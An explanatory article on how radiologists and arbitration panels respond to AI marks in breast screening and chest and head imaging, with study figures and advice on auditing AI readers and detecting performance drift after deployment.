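The Dutch second readers could add a recall but not remove one. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement in which second readers could keep or delete the first reader's boxes on the images, or add their own. Five radiologists and an AI, Breast-SlimView from the French company Hera-MI, each did a first reading of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then each read all 220 cases, seeing one first reader's boxes on each. For each second reader, the researchers chose at random which cases had the AI as first reader and in which cases to reveal whether the first reader was a human or the AI.

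The table combines human and AI first readers and counts each breast separately, which makes 1,760 second readings.

| First reader's result | Readings | Second reader left it unchanged | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer not marked | 52 | 32 | 20 cancers found |
| Cancer marked | 316 | 303 | 13 cancers dismissed |
| False alarm | 394 | 201 | 193 false alarms removed |
| Healthy breast, no mark | 998 | 943 | 55 false alarms added |

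The second readers removed 206 findings and added 75, so they acted more like arbitrators than people searching for missed findings. They found 38 per cent of the cancers that the first reader had not marked, but they also removed 13 correct marks, so the number of unreported cancers fell only from 52 to 45. False alarms fell from 394 to 256.

This suggests that a programme should hide the first reader's marks until the second reader has finished searching, if her main job is to catch missed findings. The study had no blinded second readers, so it can't show how many more cancers they would have found.

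The AI had marked all 13 of the dismissed cancers. If it supplied half of the 316 correct marks, the second readers rejected about one in twelve of the AI's correct marks and none of the radiologists'. Distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation, because in six of the 13 cases the second reader did not know the marks came from the AI. The cancers were small, with a median size of 11 millimetres. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that some of the AI's boxes were too large or too small to draw attention to the cancers, or that its many false alarms overloaded the readers.

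Second readers seemed to do better when they were told who had read first. They corrected 19.1 per cent of first-reader errors when they knew and 13.6 per cent when they did not. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, their odds of a correct decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. They removed 63 per cent of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21 per cent of its false marks on benign masses, which are harder to tell from cancer.

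The table's proportions are safer to use than its totals, because the reported specificities for human and AI first readers would imply about 300 false alarms, not 394. The readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and they recalled far more women than a real programme would. Adjusted to a cancer prevalence of 0.6 per cent, the recall rate was 16.8 per cent after a human first reading and 20.8 per cent after an AI one, compared with 3.6 per cent in the Dutch programme.

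### An AI second reader and 22 arbitrators

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of how arbitrators respond to an AI. The researchers collected old mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS screening centres in London and excluded about 4,400 women, mostly because the software could not read their images. Of the remaining 45,602 women, 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The original screen had found 352 of these cancers, 136 were interval cancers, and the next routine screen, three years later, found 235.

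The researchers compared two ways of reading each mammogram. The human arm used the opinions the two original readers had recorded. In the AI arm, Google's software replaced the second reader. A companion study had tested the same system without arbitration.

One centre sent a case to arbitration only if the two readers disagreed, and the other did so whenever either reader wanted a recall. Across the two arms, 8,732 cases went to arbitration. Twenty-two accredited screening readers, working in pairs, made new decisions on all of them, so the same group judged both arms under the same conditions. Each pair viewed the current mammogram and any from the previous round before seeing the original readers' notes. In the AI arm, the software's boxes appeared with the notes, without scores.

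The table shows how many cancers at least one reader flagged before arbitration, and how many were still flagged afterwards. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
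| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that doctors diagnosed later, compared with 51 in the human arm. Arbitration reduced these to 31 and 21. Final sensitivity over the 39 months was 49.2 per cent in the AI arm and 48.0 per cent in the human arm. Sensitivity was low in both arms because the original programme had not found half of the cancers at that screen. Warren's group concluded that the AI could replace the second reader without worsening the programme's results, but that it did not lead to earlier detection.

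The human arm's score in the first row is perfect by definition, because a cancer counts as found at that screen only if one of the original readers recalled the woman. The later cancers allow a fairer comparison.

The AI halved the number of initial readings, or cut them by 46 per cent if humans double-read the images that the software could not handle. It also raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. Across both arms, 93 per cent of the arbitrated cases were of healthy women, so the arbitrators had to find a few cancers among many false alarms.

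### The cancers that the arbitrators overruled

The arbitrators decided against recalling 93 women with cancer whom the AI had correctly recommended for recall. The original programme had found 13 of the cancers at that screen, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screen. For 84 of the 93, specialists outside the study had outlined where the cancer was or where it later appeared, and Warren and colleagues compared these outlines with the AI's boxes.

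The last two columns of the table are based on the definitions of missed and misread findings, and on the assumption that the cancer was visible on the old mammogram. They are not from the paper, which does not sort the cases by kind of error.

| What the AI marked | Women | The AI's error | The arbitrators' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cancer only | 24 | None | Misread finding |
| The cancer and other places | 20 | False positives elsewhere | Misread finding |
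| One of the woman's two or more cancers | 4 | Missed finding | One misread and one missed finding |
| Only the wrong place | 36 | Missed finding and false positive | Missed finding |

On this analysis, the arbitrators misread a correctly marked cancer in 48 of the 84 women (57 per cent). In the other 36, they were right to reject the mark, and the cancer was elsewhere in the images. Most of the errors were therefore errors of judgement, but a panel that considers only the marked places will also miss the sizeable group of women whose cancers nobody has marked.

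Some of the 36 were probably coincidences. The software marked at least one place on 7 per cent of the mammograms of healthy women. If it marked the wrong place equally often in the 371 women with later cancers, there would be about 26 such cases. The paper's figures suggest about 48, so chance could account for roughly half.

The larger uncertainty is how many of the cancers anyone could have seen. The 13 that the original programme found were visible, because a reader recalled those women at the time. If 20 to 25 per cent of the other 80 were also visible, as in the reviews of interval cancers, that would add 16 to 20 and bring the total to about a third of the 93. The share is likely to be higher where the AI marked the right place, since something in the image triggered the mark. Where the AI marked only the wrong place, its output is not evidence that the cancer was visible. If none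 of those 36 cancers was visible, nobody missed them, and the AI's only error in those cases was a false alarm.

Software may correctly mark a cancer that a radiologist can't distinguish from normal tissue, even when looking at the marked spot. In that case, the arbitrators would have had to decide whether to trust the software without being able to check it, and would not have missed or misread a visible finding. Warren's group suggests that some arbitrators may not have been able to see why the AI had recommended recall.

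The specialists who outlined the cancers also rated each as very subtle, subtle or obvious. Those ratings would help sort the 84 cases, but the specialists knew that every woman had cancer, so a firmer answer would require blind readings of the old mammograms.

Earlier mammograms, false marks and inexperience with the software help to explain the dismissals. About 75 per cent of the overruled cancers had an earlier mammogram for comparison, compared with about half of all the AI arm's arbitrated cases. The arbitrators said that the earlier images had changed their decision in 66 per cent of the overruled cancers that had them, or 71 per cent according to another passage of the paper. The software did not analyse earlier images, which gave the arbitrators a good reason to overrule it, but a slow-growing cancer can look much the same on two mammograms. The software also made an average of 1.27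 false marks per woman among those whose cancers were overruled, against 0.52 among all women with cancer. The arbitrators had only a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases to learn how the software behaved, and only one had used AI before.

The arbitrators were usually right to overrule the AI. It recommended recall for 3,124 healthy women, and they rejected 2,307 of those recalls. They overruled it on 2,400 women in total, of whom 93 (3.9 per cent) had cancer. In the human arm, by a similar calculation, about 2.3 per cent of the women whose recall the arbitrators rejected had cancer. Recalling all 2,400 would have brought back about 25 healthy women for every one with cancer. Even then, some of the 93 might have gone undiagnosed, because further tests might not have shown a cancer that was still very small.

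### How often panels act on an AI's flag

Researchers on the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study compared how a consensus panel treated flags from radiologists and from AI. Two radiologists and an AI made by Lunit independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and any flag led to a consensus discussion. The table uses figures from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

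| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| The AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, without the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |

The panel recalled women flagged only by the AI a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist, but those it recalled from the AI-only group were six times as likely to have cancer. Karin Dembrower, who led the analysis, and her colleagues think that radiologists rely less on the AI than on each other, and that programmes may therefore lose some of the AI's benefit. They also suggest that the signs the AI picked up may have been subtler.

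The 22 per cent covers only the women whom the panel recalled, so it does not show that the panel was too strict with the AI. Suppose the AI's flags included 20 obvious cancers and 1,800 clearly harmless arteries. A good panel would recall the cancers and few other women, and the share with cancer would be high even though the panel had missed none. Judging whether the panel was too strict requires knowing how many of the 1,800 women it dismissed later had cancer, especially among those it came close to recalling. Warren's long follow-up provides this kind of evidence, and some of those women did have cancer.

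*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study in north-east Scotland, which kept the AI's opinion hidden until the ordinary process had finished. In that process, two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements. If they decided against recall but the AI had recommended it, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram with the AI's marks visible. The researchers told them to recall women with subtle changes as well as obvious ones. The AI raised 1,345 of these flags among 10,889 women. The senior readers recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer, a 10.4 per cent increase on the 106 cancers found by the ordinary process.

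In arbitration, the panel's reasons for dismissing the other 1,290 women were nearly always judgements about the marked tissue. In 53.6 per cent of cases, nothing had changed since the previous mammogram. In 30.2 per cent the marked place looked benign, and in 7.0 per cent it was calcium in a blood vessel. The panel reported seeing no abnormality in only 2.4 per cent.

Of the 11 women with cancer, four had already been through ordinary arbitration, so at least one reader had flagged something on their mammograms and a third reader had decided against recall. If the flag was on the cancer, the finding was misread. For the other seven, neither original reader had asked for a recall, so each cancer was either missed or seen by a reader who dismissed it without flagging it. The researchers can't yet count cancers among the women whom the senior readers dismissed, because the three-year follow-up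 is incomplete.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German programme that added an AI to two human readers for 15,356 women. Every mammogram that the AI gave its highest risk score went to a consensus conference of the two readers and a programme director. With the AI, the conference discussed 2,264 cases instead of 1,403, recalled 838 women instead of 689, and found ten additional cancers.

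| Study | Flagged by the AI but not by the ordinary readers | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 12 |

The German conference recalled women flagged by AI about four times as often as the other panels but found a similar number of cancers per flag. Most of its extra recalls were false alarms. (In GEMINI, the flags include some women about whom the ordinary readers had disagreed.) The numbers of cancers are small, and the programmes used different software and thresholds, so the German approach could still be somewhat better at finding cancer. But a department can't assume that it will find more cancers by telling its panel to recall more readily.

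The German results also support keeping a human second reader alongside the AI. The AI missed 13 cancers that the human readers found, including four triple-negative ones, an aggressive type. Lehnen's group estimated that if the AI had replaced one of the two readers, the programme would still have found its ten extra cancers but missed four or five others. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a slow-growing type, so finding them early may benefit the women less than you would expect from the count alone.

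### What a trial of the whole pathway leaves open

The strongest evidence that AI can improve a screening programme comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

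The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reports that one radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, with the AI's marks shown only for scores of 8 or 9. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, also with the marks. Radiologists recalled the women with the highest 1 per cent of risk scores unless the AI's finding was an obvious false positive.

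| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the fall in interval cancers was not, since the true rate could be anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial still met its aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse. Lehnen and colleagues note that radiologists also did 44 per cent less screen reading. According to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, the main limitations are that the trial used one make of mammography machine, one AI product and one round of screening.

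These results are more useful than any reader study to a programme that wants to know whether the whole system works, but they don't show how it works, because the researchers changed several things at once. The marks may have led radiologists to cancers they would have overlooked. A score of 10 may have made them more suspicious of a finding they would otherwise have called benign. Sending the highest-risk mammograms to two readers could have helped with both problems, as could the rule for the top 1 per cent.

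The number of interval cancers cannot show the kind of error either, because it mixes missed, misread and invisible cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Using AI could have reduced missed findings and slightly increased misread ones and still produced these totals. To find out, researchers would have to have several radiologists read the screening mammograms of about 175 women blind, then compare the visible cancers with the AI's marks and with any record of a consensus discussion.

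A simulation can't fill this gap. Most of the 13 studies that Sossavi, Roy and Molière reviewed applied AI to old mammograms, and several inferred what an arbitrator would have decided from the original decision of a human who hadn't seen the AI's mark. This matters because in Warren's experiment, people who did see the marks overruled most of the AI's early detections.

England launched a larger trial in November 2026 that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Trials of this size could separate missed from misread findings with little extra work if arbitrators recorded, for each AI mark they overruled, whether they could see anything there and why they rejected it. Senior readers in GEMINI already gave such reasons.

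### Setting up arbitration

Programmes have little evidence on how to arbitrate. In *Review of the Evidence on the Use of Arbitration or Consensus*, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues found only 26 relevant papers and concluded that guidance was lacking even for human readers.

Studies have differed in who sits on the arbitration panel. In Warren's study, any two accredited readers on shift formed a panel, while GEMINI used two or three senior readers and the German conference included both original readers. No study compared these arrangements on the same cases. In the Dutch study, two breast specialists found most of the extra cancers, which is a reason to include a specialist. At least one member should not have read the mammogram before, since a reader who has already passed it may be reluctant to change her decision, and a new reader can also look for findings that both others missed.

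The arbitration panel needs earlier mammograms, which the AI systems in the Warren and GEMINI studies did not use. It should look at the images first and then at the AI's marks and the first reader's notes, as Warren's arbitrators did. It should then answer separately whether the marked place is suspicious and whether anything elsewhere is. The second question is easy to skip once the panel has rejected the mark, but in 36 of Warren's 84 cases it was the only one that could have led to finding the cancer.

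Warren's group suggests showing a confidence score for each mark. Scores may help the panel reject false alarms, but using them this way would also miss some cancers. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, researchers applied an AI score to abnormalities that human readers had already recalled. Dropping those with the lowest scores would have prevented 30 per cent of the false alarms, or about 600 women's recalls, but it would also have missed about 17 cancers, lowering sensitivity from 96.7 to 91.1 per cent. The panel should therefore treat a low score as evidence, but never dismiss a finding on that basis alone.

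It makes sense to tell the panel which marks came from the AI. Sossavi's second readers corrected more errors when they knew, and they dismissed almost the same number of the AI's correct marks either way. A programme can also change the default for the AI's highest scores, as the MASAI trial did, so that the panel has to justify a dismissal instead of a recall.

At present, when the panel overrules an AI flag, the woman usually waits for her next routine screen, which in Britain is three years away. A repeat mammogram after six or twelve months would give the panel the comparison over time that it most often relies on. This would suit women in whom the panel saw something at the marked place and judged it harmless, because a cancer is more likely than a scar to change. If the panel saw nothing there, a more sensitive test of the whole breast, such as MRI, would make more sense than another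 mammogram.

Nobody has tested either plan on overruled flags. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the closest evidence, the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial. An AI estimated the cancer risk of women whose mammograms readers had passed as normal, and the researchers compared MRI with no MRI in 1,315 women at high risk. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had an interval cancer, an invasive cancer over 15 millimetres or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 with MRI. That is one fewer such cancer for about every 47 women.

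The women whose AI flags Warren's arbitrators overruled were at a comparable risk, with 39 cancers per 1,000 in 39 months. But the Swedish AI selected women by general risk rather than for a mark at a particular place on the image, and the two figures count different outcomes. Rechecking every overruled AI flag would also be expensive. In Warren's study it would have meant about 2,400 extra examinations, or 5 per cent of the women screened, more than the 3.9 per cent whom the AI arm recalled. A programme could begin with the women who had the highest-scoring overruled flags and randomly assign half of them to a recheck. This would show how many cancers its panel was dismissing and whether finding them sooner made any difference to the women.

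## Auditing the AI and its readers after it goes live

An AI reader that worked well when a hospital bought it can get worse later if the hospital replaces its scanners, the maker updates the software, or the radiologists come to trust it too much. Pesapane warns that such a decline shows none of the signs that radiologists recognise as a malfunction. To notice it, a department has to record what happened in each case, review a sample of the cases and compare the results over time.

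### Four records for each case

For every image the AI analyses, the department should keep:

1. **The radiologist's first impression**, with a time stamp, saved before the AI's output appears. For the man with the cough it might be "lungs clear" or "patch, left upper zone, scar or early cancer".
2. **The AI's output as the radiologist saw it**, with the position and score of each mark, the threshold, the software version and whether she opened the result. If the software could not process the image, the log should show a failure, not silence.
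3. **The final report**, with one line of explanation whenever she overrules the AI or changes her mind because of it.
4. **The later outcome**, such as a CT scan, a biopsy, an operation or a cancer that another hospital diagnosed.

Pesapane recommends the line of explanation because a year of such notes shows where a tool fails on a department's own patients. It is just as important to note whether the radiologist opened the AI result. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists read the X-rays of 959 injured patients and could consult an AI. The AI detected 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the AI missed. Without a note of whether the result was opened, a department can't tell which of the 57 the radiologists overlooked and which they saw marked and rejected.

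Outcomes are the hardest data to collect, because radiologists seldom hear what happened to a patient. A department can search pathology results, surgical notes and discharge diagnoses, and ask the regional cancer registry to check its records for the department's patients each year.

The first impressions also help to show whether the radiologists are changing. If the first impressions include 85 per cent of the findings that doctors later confirm one year, and 75 per cent two years later, the radiologists may have begun to leave the searching to the AI. A department that keeps only final reports would not see this drop, because the AI's marks would make up for much of it.

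### Cases on which the AI and the radiologist agree

The easiest audit is to review every case in which the AI and the final report disagree. This will uncover many misread findings, because a radiologist who rejects a correct mark creates a disagreement. It will also uncover findings that only the AI or only the radiologist missed, but not a cancer that both missed or that both called a scar.

The LungIMPACT trial found that moving abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the queue did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on 93,326 X-rays that family doctors requested at five NHS trusts. An AI analysed the X-rays in both arms of the trial, and doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients.

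| Radiologist's report | AI's result | Patients with lung cancer | Median days from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

Radiologists reported 86 of these patients' films as normal. An audit of disagreements would have included 53 of the 86 patients and left out the other 33, who waited longest.

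If the AI and the radiologists had made their errors independently, they would have called only eight or nine of the same cancers normal. Some of the 33 cancers were probably invisible on the X-ray, but visible abnormalities can also be hard for both to detect. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI products on head CT scans that two radiologists at a Stockholm hospital had already read. The first radiologist missed 24 of 176 bleeds and the best AI missed 17. They both missed seven of the bleeds, compared with about two if their errors had been independent. The hospital was not using any of the products at the time, so the AI can't have influenced the radiologists.

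Even seven may be too low. All five readers called 3,517 of the 3,902 scans negative, and the researchers counted these as healthy without rechecking them. A bleed that all five missed would not show up in the study's figures. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing*, the researcher Mehrizi says the greatest danger arises "when both human and AI look at the same thing, and drift together".

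Errors can also go unnoticed when the radiologist and the AI agree that an image is abnormal. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* gives the example of a radiologist and an AI that both find a suspicious mass in the left breast. Satisfied, the radiologist stops searching and misses a small cluster of calcium specks in the right breast.

### Which cases to review

The department can divide its cases into four groups and review a different share of each.

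| Group | What it may hide | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| AI abnormal, report normal | Findings the radiologist missed or misread | All high-scoring marks, and a random sample of the rest |
| AI normal, report abnormal | Findings the AI missed, and the radiologist's false alarms | A random sample |
| Both abnormal | A shared misreading, or a second finding that both missed | A random sample, and every case where a biopsy contradicts the report |
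| Both normal | Findings that both missed or dismissed | A random sample, and every case with a later diagnosis |

If a department samples the groups at different rates, it has to weight the results. Suppose it reviews all 1,000 disagreements in a year and finds 30 missed findings. It also reviews one in 20 of the 8,400 films that the AI and the reader both called normal, and finds two more. Those two represent about 40 in that group, so the best estimate for both groups is 70 missed findings, not the 32 it found. The estimate of 40 is very rough, because two missed findings in a sample of 420 are compatible with anything from about 5 to 145 in the group.

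A random sample is a poor way to look for cancers that both the AI and the reader missed. In LungIMPACT, the AI and the reader's report agreed on about 65,000 films, and 33 of these were missed cancers. That is roughly one in 2,000, or somewhat more excluding the films that both called abnormal. A department that reviewed 500 films would probably find no missed cancers, and could conclude only that the rate was below about 0.6 per cent. To find them, it should check the earlier images of patients who were later diagnosed with cancer. Random samples are better suited to more common findings, such as small fractures or a little fluid around the lung.

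*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) offers a good model of random sampling. It describes how a British company that reads scans remotely for hospitals checked software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. To estimate the AI's sensitivity to within about 7 percentage points, the company wanted 100 to 125 scans with bleeds. It expected bleeds on about 8 per cent of scans, so it drew about 1,400 at random. Thirty radiologists audited the scans, and none checked their own earlier reports. Each auditor looked at the scan before seeing the original report and the AI's output.

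After removing duplicates, the team had 1,315 scans with 112 bleeds. The AI detected 96 of these and raised 69 false alarms. The auditors recorded a cause for each error where they could. Nine of the 16 missed bleeds were in the space around the brain, and eight of those nine were small or tiny. Movement of the patient's head caused 21 of the false alarms, tumours 15 and calcium deposits 14. Radiologists can use a list like this to judge when to distrust the software.

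Only one auditor judged each scan, and several of the paper's authors work for Qure.ai, which makes the software. The paper also compares the AI only with the auditor. When an auditor disagreed with the original report, the company handled the case separately, so we don't know how many of the 16 bleeds the first radiologist also missed. A department that copies this design should also publish how many findings both the AI and the first radiologist missed.

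### Sorting what the audit finds

With all four records, a department can classify many errors that it otherwise could not. The table shows five possible logs for the man with the cough, who has cancer.

| First impression | AI's output | Final report | The radiologist's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs clear | Marks the patch, but she never opens the result | Lungs clear | Probable missed finding |
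| Lungs clear | Marks the patch, and she opens the result | Lungs clear | Misread finding |
| Possible cancer | "Scar" | Scar | Misread finding that the AI's label probably caused |
| Scar | "Scar" | Scar | Misread finding that she made before seeing the label |
| Lungs clear | Silent | Lungs clear | Unreported finding, kind unresolved |

In the last row the AI's silence can't have caused her error, because she had already saved "lungs clear".

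Before auditors classify a finding as missed or misread, they have to check that it was visible, ideally through blind readings. In *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence*, an AI marked cancers in the spines of 37 patients before the clinical reports mentioned them. A radiologist who looked at the scans again could see the cancer in 25 patients, but could not identify it in the other 12 without the AI's help. If a department had counted all 37 as radiologists' errors, it would have been wrong about roughly a third of them.

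### Software that checks signed reports

An AI can also do part of the audit by comparing images with radiologists' signed reports. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested Oxipit software that does this on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. One program analysed the image and another extracted the findings from the report. The software flagged cases where the image seemed to show something important that the report left out, such as a nodule or a collapsed lung.

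It flagged 5,289 cases, or 21 per cent. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed them in under five hours, about three seconds each, and kept 47. Radiologists at the two hospitals confirmed 35 of these as missed findings that mattered, including 25 lung nodules. That is about 150 flags reviewed for each confirmed miss. Some flags arose only because the report was vague. In a sample of 529 flagged reports, 18 per cent used phrases such as "known extensive disease" instead of listing each finding.

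The 35 misses amount to 0.1 per cent of the films, far below the usual error rates, but this figure doesn't measure how often radiologists miss findings. It includes only findings that the AI detected and a reviewer accepted after a few seconds, and nobody checked the rejected flags against later diagnoses. Like RADAR, the method can let misread findings through, as Topff and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't flag a nodule that the report calls benign.

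Other projects have needed far less human work because they set narrower conditions. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a US health system that used an AI to look for bleeding in the head, clots in the lungs and broken necks on CT. Its software alerted the quality team only if the report was negative, the AI gave a high probability of disease, and the radiologist had never opened the AI's result. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* looked only for lung clots on scans ordered to examine the heart.

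| Project | Images | Flags | Confirmed misses | Flags per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topff and colleagues | 25,104 chest X-rays | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |
| *Cross-Check QA* | 111,674 CT scans | 46 | 26 | 1.8 |
| Incidental lung clots | 1,534 heart CT scans | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |

The third condition in *Cross-Check QA* effectively selects for missed findings, because it leaves out every case in which the radiologist opened the AI's result and rejected it. Some of the excluded cases would be misread findings, so a department that adopts this filter needs another way to sample them. In the lung-clot study, 12 of the 17 flagged scans showed a clot, but the radiologist had reported two of those clots and the text program had overlooked the sentence.

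LungIMPACT, by contrast, had expert radiologists review most of the films on which the AI and the report disagreed. There were 28,261 such films (30 per cent), and the experts reviewed 26,505 of them. According to the abstract, they found something needing action in 6,750. That number seems to include 1,756 films that nobody reviewed, because the experts' recommendations add up to only 4,994, or 19 per cent of the reviewed films. Most of those were minor findings for the family doctor to follow up. The experts suspected lung cancer on 672 films, and doctors later diagnosed it in 232 of these cases. Some of the disagreements were the AI's errors, so the figures don't show how many findings radiologists had missed. Few departments could have an expert look again at almost a third of their chest X-rays.

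Language models can check the text of a report without the image. With the three-step method in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025), a person had to review 88 of 1,000 reports, compared with 192 when the model checked them in one step. Such a check can catch a conclusion that contradicts the findings above it, but not a missed finding, because the report doesn't mention it.

### How many cancers it takes to notice a change

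Suppose a breast-screening programme wants to know whether an update has raised the AI's miss rate from 10 to 15 per cent of cancers. The number of confirmed cancers it needs in each period, before and after the update, is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and p is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent if nothing has changed (in a two-sided test). The 0.842 gives the programme an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change if it is real. With miss rates of 0.10 and 0.15, n is about 686. At a prevalence of 0.6 per cent, it takes about 114,000 screens to include 686 cancers.

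| Miss rate rises from 10% to | Cancers needed in each period | Screens needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 686 | 114,000 |
| 20% | 199 | 33,000 |
| 30% | 62 | 10,000 |

A programme that screens 30,000 women a year would take nearly four years to collect the cancers for the first row, and another four for the comparison. It would also have to wait for interval cancers and the next screening round to reveal the cancers that everyone missed. By then the maker would probably have updated the software several times.

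A change in the AI's recall rate is much easier to detect. About 2,550 women in each period are enough to tell a recall rate of 6 per cent from one of 8 per cent, and the programme doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But the recall rate barely reflects missed cancers. If the AI began to miss 15 per cent of cancers instead of 10, the recall rate would fall by only 0.03 percentage points.

### What Google's software did at 12 screening sites

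The difference between the two measures mattered when Google ran its mammography software live. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same system that arbitrators often overruled in Warren's study. They first applied it to old mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services and followed the women's records for 39 months.

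| | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Recall rate | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

As in Warren's study, sensitivity is low because the count includes cancers that doctors found up to three years later. The AI flagged 25 per cent of the interval cancers but marked the exact place in only 58 per cent of those, so it located about one in seven. It did especially well on women attending for the first time, who had no earlier images for comparison. It recalled 7.1 per cent of them, compared with 11.8 per cent for the first reader, and found at least as many cancers.

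In the old data, the AI's recall rate already differed between machine models, which was a warning. Most of the mammograms came from Hologic machines. The AI recalled 6.3 per cent of women on images from Hologic's older model and 10.9 per cent on images from a newer one.

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team connected the software to 12 sites of two London services. The software analysed new mammograms as they arrived, but readers did not see its results, which affected nobody's care. The team had set a threshold for each service using data from around 2016. After about two weeks, the team compared the AI's recall rates with the first readers' and raised the thresholds.

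| | AI's recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, before the reset | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, after the reset | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, before the reset | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, after the reset | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. The AI narrowly met that target at service 1, but at service 2 its recall rate was still more than 5 points above the first reader's after the reset.

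The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, so the software still ranked the women as well as before. But its scores had shifted overall, so the old threshold was now in the wrong place. Kelly and colleagues list several likely causes from the eight years between the two sets of images, including newer machines, human readers who recalled fewer healthy women, and a different mix of patients. They expect a new threshold to correct moderate shifts, but think a large change in how machines take images may require retraining the model.

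The reset shows that a department can correct an excess of false alarms within weeks. With only three months of follow-up and 73 cancers, the team couldn't tell how many cancers were missed because of the correction. If the scores had drifted down instead of up, the AI would have marked fewer healthy women but also fewer cancers, and a service that relied on the recall rate might have mistaken the falling rate for an improvement.

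Two months of data were also not enough to check whether the AI worked equally well for different groups of women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that this takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations by their conversion. At their own detection rate, it would take closer to 20,000 to 26,000. Only a national audit could collect that many examinations for the smallest ethnic groups.

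Practical obstacles were almost as large. Eight of the nine services the team interviewed still used paper to route cases from one reader to the next. The national screening software could not receive the AI's results automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI does not give. Before buying an AI reader, a hospital should check whether its systems can store the AI's output, because it cannot audit the AI without that record.

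### A stored set of test images

In an editorial on the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser pointed out that readers used to a good AI may not notice when its performance changes after an update to the software or the mammography machine. According to Hall, she thinks the most reliable solution is for each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

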